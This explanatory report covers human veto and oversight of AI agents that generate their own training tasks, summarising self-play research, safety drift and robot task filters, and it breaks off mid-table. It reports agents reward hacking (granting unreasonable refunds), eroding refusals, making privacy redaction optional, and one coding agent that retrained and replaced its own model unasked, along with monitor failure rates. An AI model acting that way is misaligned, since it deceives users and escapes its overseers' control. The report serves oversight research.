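# Human review of an AI agent's self-chosen training tasks: veto, injection and the gradual reduction of oversight

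## How an agent chooses its own training tasks

An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses or generates an AI agent's next training tasks without a person picking each one. Researchers have built such procedures for game-playing agents, robots and, more recently, large language models that write their own mathematics and programming problems. The procedures save people the labour of writing tasks, and they can keep providing suitable tasks after an agent has outgrown a fixed set. But they also make a decision that people used to make, and that decision matters because what an agent practises shapes what it becomes. Human review gives people back some control over it. A reviewer (a person, or sometimes another machine) judges a proposed task or plan before the agent uses it. A veto is a refusal that stops the task, plan or action. An injection is a person's addition of tasks, examples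 or directions to the curriculum. As the number of acceptable proposals grows, the people in charge may decide to review a smaller share of them. No known study has tested veto, injection and this gradual reduction together, so the evidence comes from work on the separate parts.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that wrote instructions and then practised following them. After 1,000 rounds, the model produced a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank and surfaces by itself after 20 minutes. Nobody reviewed the request before the model trained on it. A reviewer might have refused the task because a scoring model grades the answers, and fluent building instructions could earn a high grade even though anyone who followed them could drown. A second reviewer might then have added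 a task in which a hobbyist asks for the same submarine and an answer counts as good only if it explains that the design would kill its passenger. This is a value-laden task, one that an agent does well only by respecting a norm such as honesty or care for bystanders.

### One pass through the loop

The training system has three components: a proposer (called the challenger in some papers) that suggests tasks, a solver that attempts them and trains on the results, and a verifier that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one language model is both proposer and solver, and an ordinary Python interpreter is the verifier.

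A pass starts from the task pool, a store of earlier tasks. The system draws a few at random, shows them to the model and prompts it for a different task. The model generates a short program and an input for it. For example, the program might add up the even numbers in a list, and the input might be the list 3, 4, 10.

The program then goes through a validity check. Python runs it and records the output, here 14, as the correct answer. A program fails the check if it crashes, returns nothing or gives different outputs on two runs. It also fails if it calls certain Python packages, a rule that Zhao and colleagues label "program safety". This rule protects the computer that runs the programs, but does not test whether a task is good for a model to practise.

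The solver then sees part of the task and must supply the rest. It may get the program and the list and have to predict the output, 14, or get the program and 14 and have to find a list that produces 14. In the third type of task, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program. Python compares each answer with the recorded one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

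In the last step, reinforcement learning updates the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's and solver's scores update the same model together. Every valid proposal also joins the pool, whatever reward it earned. A reviewer who vetoes a task therefore has to delete it from the pool. If the veto only cancelled the proposer's reward, the system could still draw the task as an example for later proposals or as filler for a short training batch.

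Zhao and colleagues started training with a single program, which returns its input unchanged, and note that the model could have started without it. The average score of their seven-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics and programming tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, exceeding the scores of comparable models trained on thousands of human-selected problems.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, in turn. The proposer first learns to write mathematics questions while the solver stays frozen. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct, so the method does not need the interpreter. Questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one go into the solver's training set, and the rest are discarded. The solver then trains on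 this set, and the cycle repeats.

The verifier in R-Zero is the solver's own majority vote, which becomes less accurate as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues checked the vote on 200 questions from each round, treating the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The vote matched those answers on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The four-billion-parameter model still gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests over those three rounds, then lost some of that gain in a fourth.

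### What the proposer earns

Both systems pay the proposer a learnability reward, a score for tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A task that the solver always passes has nothing left to teach, and one that it never passes offers no successful attempt to learn from. Write p for the solver's success rate on a task. R-Zero pays 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, less a penalty for repetition, and never less than zero. Absolute Zero pays 1 − p when p is above 0, and otherwise 0. With eight attempts at each task, the two rules give these rewards:

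| Successes in 8 attempts | p | R-Zero, before the penalty | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight attempts is a realistic number. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses it and discards problems with zero or eight successes before training the solver. The bottom row cannot occur in R-Zero, which counts an answer as a success if it matches the most common answer. At least one answer always does, so the lowest possible count is 1, when all eight answers differ.

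When a group of similarly worded questions fills a quarter of the batch, the repetition penalty subtracts 0.25 from the score of each question in the group. A question with four successes in eight attempts then drops from 1 to 0.75, and one with seven successes drops from 0.25 to 0. Without the penalty, the model's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

The two rules differ most on the task that the solver passes once in eight tries. R-Zero gives it a quarter of the maximum reward. Absolute Zero gives it a higher reward than any other task in the table, even though Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as favouring moderate difficulty. A reviewer of an Absolute Zero curriculum should therefore expect the highest rewards to go to proposals that the solver has almost never completed. These proposals also come with the least evidence of how the solver behaves.

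Neither formula includes a term for safety or value. The only information about a task that either one uses is the solver's success rate, plus, in R-Zero, a count of similarly worded tasks. A program that sorts a list of names and a program that picks out the most gullible people on it earn the same reward if the solver succeeds half the time on each. Absolute Zero's package ban does affect the proposer's score, because a proposal that fails the validity check counts as a formatting error and scores −1. A reviewer's veto could be scored the same way, though neither system has one.

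The rules do not guarantee sensible tasks either. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) starts from the same medium-difficulty score as R-Zero and warns that it often leads to reward hacking, or earning the score without doing what the designers intended. The proposer learns to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult. Under a majority vote, for example, a question with two equally natural readings may split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward. *Skill Self-Play* therefore adds a gate that rewards only well-formed tasks. Kuba and colleagues, whose method produced the submarine, use a blunter rule that rewards the proposer more the worse the solver scores, with no cut-off for impossible tasks. They added a separate quality rating after some runs had degenerated into nonsense.

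### From Alice and Bob to the methods of 2026

The use of a proposer and a solver goes back at least to Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017). *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* splits one agent into two, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world, for example by flipping a light switch or opening a door, and Bob must then undo or repeat what she did. If Bob takes longer than Alice, she is rewarded by the difference, so her best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Other researchers used a program that tracked the agent's success rates and chose the tasks on which they were changing fastest, an approach known as learning progress. By 2025 language models could write the tasks themselves, and Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Language Self-Play all ran without human-written training problems.

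An agent can keep making progress on pointless tasks, such as collecting one piece of wood, then two, then three. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) addresses this by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. The method was tested in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 dull variations on them and 1,023 tasks that the agent could not do. The system set the odds of practising each task according to the agent's learning progress, and multiplied those odds by 0.001 if GPT-3 labelled the task boring. An agent that drew its tasks at random learned 4, including 3 of the interesting ones. An agent guided by learning progress alone learned 55, including 9 interesting ones, and an agent guided by both learning progress and GPT-3 learned 82, including 14 interesting ones.

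OMNI applies a human standard to the choice of tasks indirectly, by using a model to predict what people would find interesting. Whether a task is interesting is a different question from whether it is acceptable, and the factor of 0.001 applied to boring tasks is not quite a veto, because they can still come up. But OMNI applies its standard at the right stage of task selection, and a reviewer could judge harm at the same stage.

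The self-play methods of 2026 mostly extend the loop to new material or change how the proposer is rewarded. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions that the solver must answer by searching for information. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists several related methods, including Agent0, which adds tool use; SPICE, which draws questions from documents; and R-Few, which guides the proposer with labelled examples. The most interesting change for human oversight is in *CompassPlay* (2026), which calculates the direction in which a proposed task would change the solver's parameters and rewards the proposer when it matches the direction given by a reference set of problems. In its programming experiments, the reference set is fixed and comes from outside the loop, so whoever picks it can steer the curriculum without reading the proposed tasks.

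### Where people still come in

In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) rank methods of generating experience by how much of the objective a human still has to supply. They remark that "each step removes another human check from the loop". Humans supply the most with synthetic data, where people choose and demonstrate the task and software multiplies the demonstrations. MimicGen, for example, turned about 200 demonstrations into more than 50,000. Next come diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, which can produce new camera views with matching movements, and imagination, in which the robot practises inside a learned simulation of the world. A human still sets the objective in all of these, but not in an autonomous curriculum. Eureka, for instance, has a language model write the reward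 as program code, and its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks in its tests. Humans supply the least in autonomous task discovery, where a system such as RoboGen proposes the task, builds a simulation for it and selects a method of learning it.

Some human checks remain even when oversight is reduced. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks language-model training on a similar scale. Even at its highest level, where tasks, rewards and model all develop together, people supply the intent, the safety constraints and independent oversight. People can apply checks at five points in the loop: the task pool, the proposal, the plan, the execution and the result.

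The task pool is the natural place for an injection, because its contents influence later proposals. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, compared what language models propose with and without a set of 175 seed instructions. With the seeds, the proposals moved towards the seed set and in most cases became more varied. They warn, however, that the loop can amplify any bias in the seeds.

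A reviewer who reads the proposal catches the submarine before the solver starts working on it. But one round of R-Zero has 8,000 questions, and reviewing them at half a minute each would take one reader about 67 hours.

When an agent acts in several steps, its plan matters because a harmless task can have a harmful plan. For example, an agent could clear a table by sweeping the glasses onto the floor. The clearest cases come from robotics, including AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that screens the tasks a language model proposes for a fleet of robots. Absolute Zero has no separate planning stage, but its models often began writing step-by-step plans as comments in their code, and a reviewer could read these.

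A person can stop the agent partway through a task, which matters far more when the agent is a physical robot than when it is doing arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues propose a "human envelope" around the robot's learning, in which people can pause the learning, return the robot to an earlier state known to be good, and lock components such as a tested walking controller against change. Of the five layers of defence in their scheme, this is the only one that remains available after an update has gone through.

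After the verifier scores an answer, a person can correct the score before it changes the solver. By the third round, R-Zero's majority vote was wrong on more than a third of questions, so a reviewer would have many errors to correct.

Two measures describe the quality of a reviewer's work, wherever the review takes place. Recall is the share of unsuitable tasks that the reviewer refuses, and a false refusal is the veto of an acceptable task. If 10 of 100 proposals are unsuitable, a reviewer who refuses 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 good ones has a recall of 80% and has made nine false refusals. In practice, "reducing oversight" means lowering the review rate, which is the share of proposals that the reviewer looks at.

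Overseers usually reduce oversight because of trust, their estimate that unreviewed tasks will turn out acceptable. Trust can rise while the agent's reliability stays the same or falls. Reliability can fall because of drift, an unintended change in an agent's behaviour or choice of tasks that builds up over self-directed training. For example, a model's safety behaviour can decline after it trains on its own output, even when no single task seemed to warrant refusal.

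## How self-chosen tasks can change an agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour can drift in several ways, and a reviewer who watches for one can miss another. The agent may refuse less or become less cautious, carrying out requests it used to decline or clicking links it used to avoid. It may start reward hacking. It may also choose a narrower range of tasks, until it practises only variations of a few. Most measurements so far concern refusals, because researchers can take harmful requests from existing test sets and have a program grade the answers.

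### Refusals before and after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares four Absolute Zero models with the models they started from, using four safety tests. Three of the tests consist of harmful requests with no trick to get round the model's safeguards: 400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,000 in SALAD-Bench. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, has 160 requests for malicious code and was run only on the two coding models. The table gives the percentage of safe answers (for RedCode-Gen, refusals) before and after self-play.

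| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell, by about 3 to 12 percentage points on the general tests. The drop was larger on malicious code, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing only one. A plausible reason is that Absolute Zero trains models only on programming problems, and a request for malware resembles those problems more than, for example, a request for a threatening letter does.

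To see when the losses occurred, Shao and colleagues ran the self-play themselves on two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually over the whole run.

They also tested SEAgent, which operates desktop software with a mouse and keyboard, on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky situations in computer use. A curriculum generator sets SEAgent's practice tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. The unsafe completion rate, the share of cases in which the agent carried out the risky act, rose from 39.5% before the self-generated curriculum to 55.3% after it. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on cases involving CAPTCHAs. The 140 cases cover ten categories, so the figure for any one category rests on few examples. The original agent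 explicitly refused harmful instructions, but the trained one began carrying out a request to slip a horrific picture into an ordinary video and frighten people on social media.

Greater competence may explain some of this rise. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary word-processor tasks went from 4.4% to 31.8% over the same training, and an agent that completes more tasks will complete more harmful ones too. But competence can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o also judged the agent's intentions, and unsafe ones became more common in most risk categories.

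### When every task looks acceptable

Harmful training material is an unlikely cause of the drop in safety after self-play. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that the seven-billion-parameter coding model had produced during self-play, and found ordinary programming exercises with no harmful content. They then trained the original model to imitate the correctly solved exercises, without any reinforcement learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% measured after self-play. They suspect that the pressure to complete tasks overwrites shallow refusal habits. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one comparison on one model.

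This is a problem for anyone relying on a veto, because a reviewer looking for harmful tasks would have found none to refuse and could have correctly approved the entire curriculum. The harm is also spread thinly across training. A fall of seven points on HarmBench means 28 more unsafe answers out of 400. Over 200 training steps, that averages about one more every seven steps, and each step uses a whole batch of tasks.

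Shao and colleagues tried to restore the general seven-billion-parameter model's safety by briefly training it further on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

Harmless experience can have a similar effect even when the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes on how they handled earlier tasks and read the most relevant ones before starting a new task. The researchers supplied the tasks, so the study tests the effect of accumulating experience, not of letting the agent choose what to practise. Seven language models collected notes from harmless web or household tasks and then faced harmful ones. The share of harmful requests that the agent carried out (the attack success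 rate) rose for every model on all three test sets. On 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A longer prompt can itself affect a model's behaviour, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran a control that replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions, close to its original 37%. The content of the notes therefore caused the increase. Agents that read more notes at a time also behaved less safely, although each note was harmless.

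Human annotators then reviewed the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o's browser tasks, they attributed half of the cases to general-purpose procedures. In another 45%, the notes contained steps that are safe in some settings but dangerous in others, such as lighting a flame, which is dangerous in a house. Records of completed tasks contain many instructions for proceeding but almost none about when to stop.

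The long-term effect is less clear. In the longest run, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its attack success rate on one benchmark rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The increase was small, but the rate never returned to its starting level.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) links earlier updates to later failures more directly by pairing each evolving agent with one that cannot change. Both work as a personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the evolving agent first handles five everyday requests and may respond to feedback by rewriting its instructions, memory or tools. None of these requests includes an instruction to weaken safety. The researchers then freeze the evolving agent and give both agents five new tasks,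 all of which an agent can complete without breaking a safety rule.

Across three recent models in SEABench, the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their unchanged counterparts failed none. This exaggerates the gap, because the search procedure looked for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the evolving agent would fail. A fairer comparison includes the candidate tests that the search discarded. Across all 3,435 attempts, the evolving agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Even this comparison is biased towards the researchers' hypothesis, since the procedure kept rewriting prompts to expose failures in the evolving agents. SEABench is good evidence that useful updates can cause later failures, but it doesn't estimate how often they would do so in normal use.

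An overseer might approve the updates because they were useful. The evolving agents completed 340 of the 720 final tasks, while the unchanged agents completed 257. But one agent built itself a tool that made redacting private details optional, when it had previously been the default. The request that led to the tool would have looked fine to a reviewer, and the agent's later plan to use it might have too. Das and colleagues tried a monitor that reads one model's reasoning and blocks responses likely to do harm. It stopped about 90% of harmful responses when the fault was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when it was in a tool.

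Reviewing tasks isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour can get worse without any sign of it in the task list. Someone also has to test the agent itself at regular intervals, preferably with the same requests each time and alongside an unchanged copy.

### Learning what earns a high score

Reward hacking can arrive much more suddenly than the slow loss of refusals. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent with a memory of past conversations and their customer ratings. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to please customers. An overseer deciding at round 50 whether to relax oversight would have seen no sign of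 the problem in the test results.

In a related experiment, the researchers wrote memories in which bad conduct earned high ratings. A medical assistant, for example, had scored well for reassuring patients and badly for sending them to hospital. Without the memories, no model behaved unsafely in any of the 40 cases. In one run with them, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. These figures measure how readily a model copies a bad precedent, not how often an agent left to itself would accumulate such a skewed record.

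Changes to the weights can have the same result. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks that limit what the agent may do. Before training, the model completed the task safely under restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only task success, it did so in 25.0%, even though it was given the relevant rules. When the researchers reduced the reward for any attempt that broke a rule, the figure rose to 91.7%, and the model also got more useful work done than before training.

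This is perhaps the most hopeful result on drift, because it suggests that the cause is a term missing from the reward, as it is in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, and not an unavoidable effect of training. The remedy depends on a program that can detect each violation, and the researchers designed their tasks to make that possible. Dishonesty or carelessness towards a bystander would be harder to detect automatically.

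### Where the safety scores improved

Self-play does not always weaken refusals. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a supervising language model could limit drift, and trained six models without one for comparison. The table shows these six models before and after self-play. Attack success is an average over HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, and lower is safer. Resistance is the share of 41 cases in which the model did not follow a bad precedent planted in its memory, as in the medical example above, and higher is safer.

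| Method and model size | Attack success, % | Resistance to reward hacking, % |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters | 20.1 → 16.0 | 56.1 → 29.3 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 19.2 → 12.8 | 61.0 → 34.1 |
| Absolute Zero, coding, 3 billion | 15.6 → 24.1 | 53.7 → 58.5 |
| Absolute Zero, general, 7 billion | 20.9 → 19.7 | 56.1 → 36.6 |
| Absolute Zero, coding, 7 billion | 18.2 → 21.1 | 58.5 → 53.7 |
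| Absolute Zero, coding, 14 billion | 13.7 → 15.6 | 73.2 → 65.9 |

The larger R-Zero model became safer on all three sets of harmful requests, but it resisted only 14 of 41 bad precedents, down from 25. The steepest drop was in financial advice, where it went from resisting all ten to resisting four. An overseer who tracked only refusals would have concluded that training was making the model safer and might have cut back on review. The test's small size matters more for the coding models, where a change of two or three cases could easily be chance.

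The general Absolute Zero model's average attack success rate also barely changed, but this average hid opposite changes on two benchmarks: the rate fell from 23.5% to 11.5% on HarmBench and rose from 19.3% to 30.5% on SALAD-Bench. Shao and colleagues had found that safety declined on HarmBench for a model of the same size trained with the same method. Different starting points may explain some of the disagreement, since Shi and colleagues began with a version that had already learned to follow instructions and Shao's team began with one that had not.

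*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) goes further and argues, from experiments and a theoretical analysis, that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without reducing safety. This partly fits the results of Shao and colleagues, whose coding model lost 7 points on HarmBench from self-play and 18 from imitating the same solutions. The two papers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing safety at all. On the present evidence it probably can for some models and some tests, so an overseer has no general rule to rely on and good reason to measure each system separately.

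### From small models to frontier agents

Most of the models that trained on their own tasks in these studies have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable ("frontier") systems. The exception is AgentGen, a planning agent built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Shao and colleagues also found less safe after it trained on self-generated tasks. Many of the smaller models were not very safe to start with. Before any self-play, the four models that Shao and colleagues took from Absolute Zero gave unsafe answers to between 18% and 45% of the plainly worded harmful requests, depending on the model and the test. A frontier model with much heavier safety training might keep its refusals better, or it might lose more of them because it starts with more. The results from small models show that self-play on harmless tasks can erode refusals, but they can't be used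 to predict the size of the effect in frontier models.

Larger models can also drift through memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder distil strategies from three rounds of routine software repairs. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In SEABench, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna failed 72 of 240 tests and Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, failed 146. But all of these cases left the models' weights fixed, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a frontier model trained on its own curriculum.

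Refusal benchmarks can also score incompetence as caution. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined the household tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned unsafe and attributed 39% of the changes mainly to notes that had corrected the format of its output. Before that, the agent had failed to produce a usable plan, and the benchmark had counted the failure as safe. Because the benchmarks contain only openly harmful requests, a model can refuse them all and still be careless with a user's medical records while booking an appointment.

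Finally, an agent may train outside the curriculum. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent assigned to correct an application's wrong answers. Without being told to train anything, the agent retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and itself. Task review covers only training submitted for review, so it would not have caught this unless the agent had also needed approval to access the weights and training tools.

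## Vetoing a task or a plan

A veto is binding, whereas a low score only makes a task less likely to come up. A veto also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer hasn't answered by the time the agent is ready. The system can wait or go ahead, but if it goes ahead, it treats every proposal the reviewer overlooked as approved.

### Four things a reviewer can refuse

Suppose a household robot that chooses its own practice tasks proposes to move a bread knife from the kitchen counter to a drawer. A reviewer could veto the task, the robot's plan for it, a single action during the attempt, or the training update that follows.

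Vetoing a task keeps the robot away from the knife altogether, and it takes little time because the reviewer reads only one sentence. But that sentence leaves out most of what makes moving a knife dangerous, so the reviewer may approve a task and the robot may then move the knife blade first, or the reviewer may veto a task that the robot would have done safely.

A plan veto applies to the steps of a task, such as gripping the handle, crossing the kitchen and opening the drawer. A reviewer who notices that the route passes a child's high chair can refuse the route without refusing the task. The plan can't include anything the robot has failed to notice or anyone about to walk in, and reviewing it only helps if the robot then follows it.

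An action veto stops a movement in progress, for example when someone steps into the arm's path. It can respond to events that nobody foresaw, but it comes after the movement has started, so a robot carrying a knife will still be holding it when it stops. A forced detour can also leave the robot in a position it has never practised from. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training robots on more varied demonstrations, such as curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, so that they can still finish the task after a safety filter pushes them off course. An action veto can also miss harms that don't show up in any single movement, such as when a robot moves slowly and smoothly but puts the knife in a drawer that a toddler can open.

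An update veto either keeps a finished attempt out of training or rejects the version of the agent that training produced. If the robot swings the blade past the cat and puts the knife away, the verifier records a success and the next update makes the swing more likely. Discarding the attempt prevents that, though it can't undo an injury.

The reviewer of an update can also lack the information needed to detect a hazard. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own working instructions. A gate admits a new fact only if it cites a reading from the robot's tools, which keeps out guessed numbers. Seven test episodes were still unsafe. All seven involved self-improved versions, though the original version grasped objects less often and so had fewer chances to hit anything. Simulator replays traced all seven to the rear of the gripper's right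 finger, which sits 12 millimetres below the point that the tools report. No tool measured that part of the finger, so the gate could not have admitted a fact about it.

A model's refusals also depend on whether it is writing about a task or carrying it out. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models five hazardous instructions. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when a knife lay next to a loaf and a baby doll. Another was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, 84% of requests to write a plan for a robot they were told they controlled, and 19% of requests when they steered a simulated arm from camera images. Six of the models also controlled a real robot in the same way, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials.

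Refusals on the real robot also came almost entirely at the start, with only 12 of 214 coming partway through a task. In 11 of those 12, the warning sign was already visible in the first camera image. No separate reviewer took part in these trials, but the results suggest that checking a written plan can catch hazards that the same model overlooks when it controls the arm. The check needs an accurate description of the scene. The written requests supplied one, but two of the models described the doll as a bag when working from the real robot's cameras.

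Developers need to test each kind of refusal separately, because a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists different benchmarks for refusing hazardous tasks, staying within a robot's physical limits and intervening in time.

### AutoRT's written rules and its filter

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chose tasks for Google DeepMind's office robots for about seven months. It used 53 robots in four buildings to collect about 77,000 episodes, or recorded attempts, as training data. A robot model trained partly on that data improved modestly, for example from 1 success in 10 to 3 in 10 at wiping.

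In each cycle, a robot drove to a place with objects. A vision-language model, which turns images into text, described the scene and named five objects. A language model then proposed tasks, following a list of rules called a robot constitution. A filter, which was a second prompt to a language model with the same rules, checked each proposed task. It either named a suitable way to carry out the task or rejected it and gave a reason. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

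The constitution begins with a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Ahn and colleagues removed the duty to prevent harm through inaction and ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to endanger the robots than the other way round. Further rules forbid tasks involving people, animals, electrical objects or anything sharp, "such as a knife". They therefore exclude any task with the bread knife, however careful the plan. The last rules cover the robot's physical limits and forbid it to lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms.

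The filter could assign a task to a scripted picking program, to a learned control model called RT-2, or to a person operating the robot remotely. The scripted program ran 73,293 episodes and succeeded in 21%, RT-2 ran 936 and succeeded in 4.7%, and the operators ran 3,060 and succeeded in 82%.

To evaluate the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the system had generated across 64 scenes, judging 228 acceptable and 31 unsuitable, meaning either unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter refused 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a recall of 55%, and reduced the share of unsuitable tasks from 12% to 6.5%. It also refused 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 refusals were mistakes, though Ahn and colleagues consider refusing too much the lesser error. Their figures don't separate unsafe tasks from impossible ones, so the filter's recall on unsafe tasks alone could be higher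 or lower.

All 14 missed tasks came up while the system was generating work for the human operators, using a prompt that asked for "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions". The operators rejected all 14. This is encouraging, but they had advantages that someone approving a list of proposals lacks. They considered one task at a time, with the robot in front of the objects, and they were about to carry out each task themselves, so they would have had to work out how to do it. A long list also tires the reviewer.

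The operators' check covered only the episodes they carried out, about 4% of the total. For the rest, humans exercised control mainly through action vetoes. Outside barricaded areas, a supervisor had to keep every robot in sight, usually three to five at a time, and could press a physical stop button. The robots also paused automatically if the force on a joint grew too large. Staff removed unsafe objects from the rooms in advance, so the filter probably had fewer hazards to screen out than it would in an ordinary kitchen. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), that prompting a model with rules and having it check itself "alone cannot guarantee safety".

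Ahn and colleagues also tested the rules in five scenes containing lifelike toy animals, sharp items or people. They generated tasks with three different prompts and filtered each set with and without the constitution.

| Prompt used to generate tasks | Suitable before filtering | Unsuitable tasks refused without rules | Unsuitable tasks refused with rules | Suitable after filtering with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
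| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 35 of 41 (85%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| With rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The paper prints 26 of 39 where the table has 10 of 15. The other counts imply 10 of 15, and both fractions give the same percentage.

The written rules helped at both stages, but the filter had its highest recall on tasks that the prompt had made blatantly unsafe and its lowest on tasks proposed under the rules. A plausible explanation is that the rules had already removed the obvious cases, leaving tasks that a language model reading the same rules would misjudge again. The counts are small, but the 55% in the ordinary sample fits the pattern. An overseer who tests a reviewer only with blatantly unsafe examples will probably overestimate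 its recall on real proposals.

### What later robots do

Later robots have better filters. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used models to write the rules from images of dangerous situations and hospital injury reports. A model using the best set of generated rules agreed with humans 84.3% of the time on whether instructions were undesirable, and the generated rules did better than hand-written ones.

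Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, gave a safety constitution to Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a planning model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The model refused 846 of 1,121 unsafe tasks, or about 75%. This is higher than AutoRT's 55%, but the two tests differ. Lin and colleagues also counted a plan as a refusal if it removed the hazard or substituted a safer task, and they had no acceptable tasks on which to measure false refusals. For 20.2% of the refused tasks, adding an everyday object to the picture could make the model comply.

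Developers have also put more effort into the action veto. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. The model can also bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a robot arm that proposes its own tasks and practises for up to eight hours without supervision. A safety filter keeps the arm within conservative workspace limits, but such a filter would still let it pick up a knife inside them.

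### What a refusal teaches the proposer

When a reviewer vetoes a task, the training system can drop it, withhold the proposer's reward for it, or penalise the proposer. These options have different effects because many systems, including *Skill Self-Play*, compare each proposal's reward with the average of its group and make above-average proposals more likely.

Suppose the household robot practises in simulation and proposes four tasks. Under R-Zero's rule, wiping the table earns 1 and stacking plates earns 0.5. Pushing a chair earns 0 because the robot always succeeds at it. Moving the knife would also earn 1, but a reviewer vetoes it.

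| Effect of the veto | Knife task's reward | Group average | Knife task against average | Chair task against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
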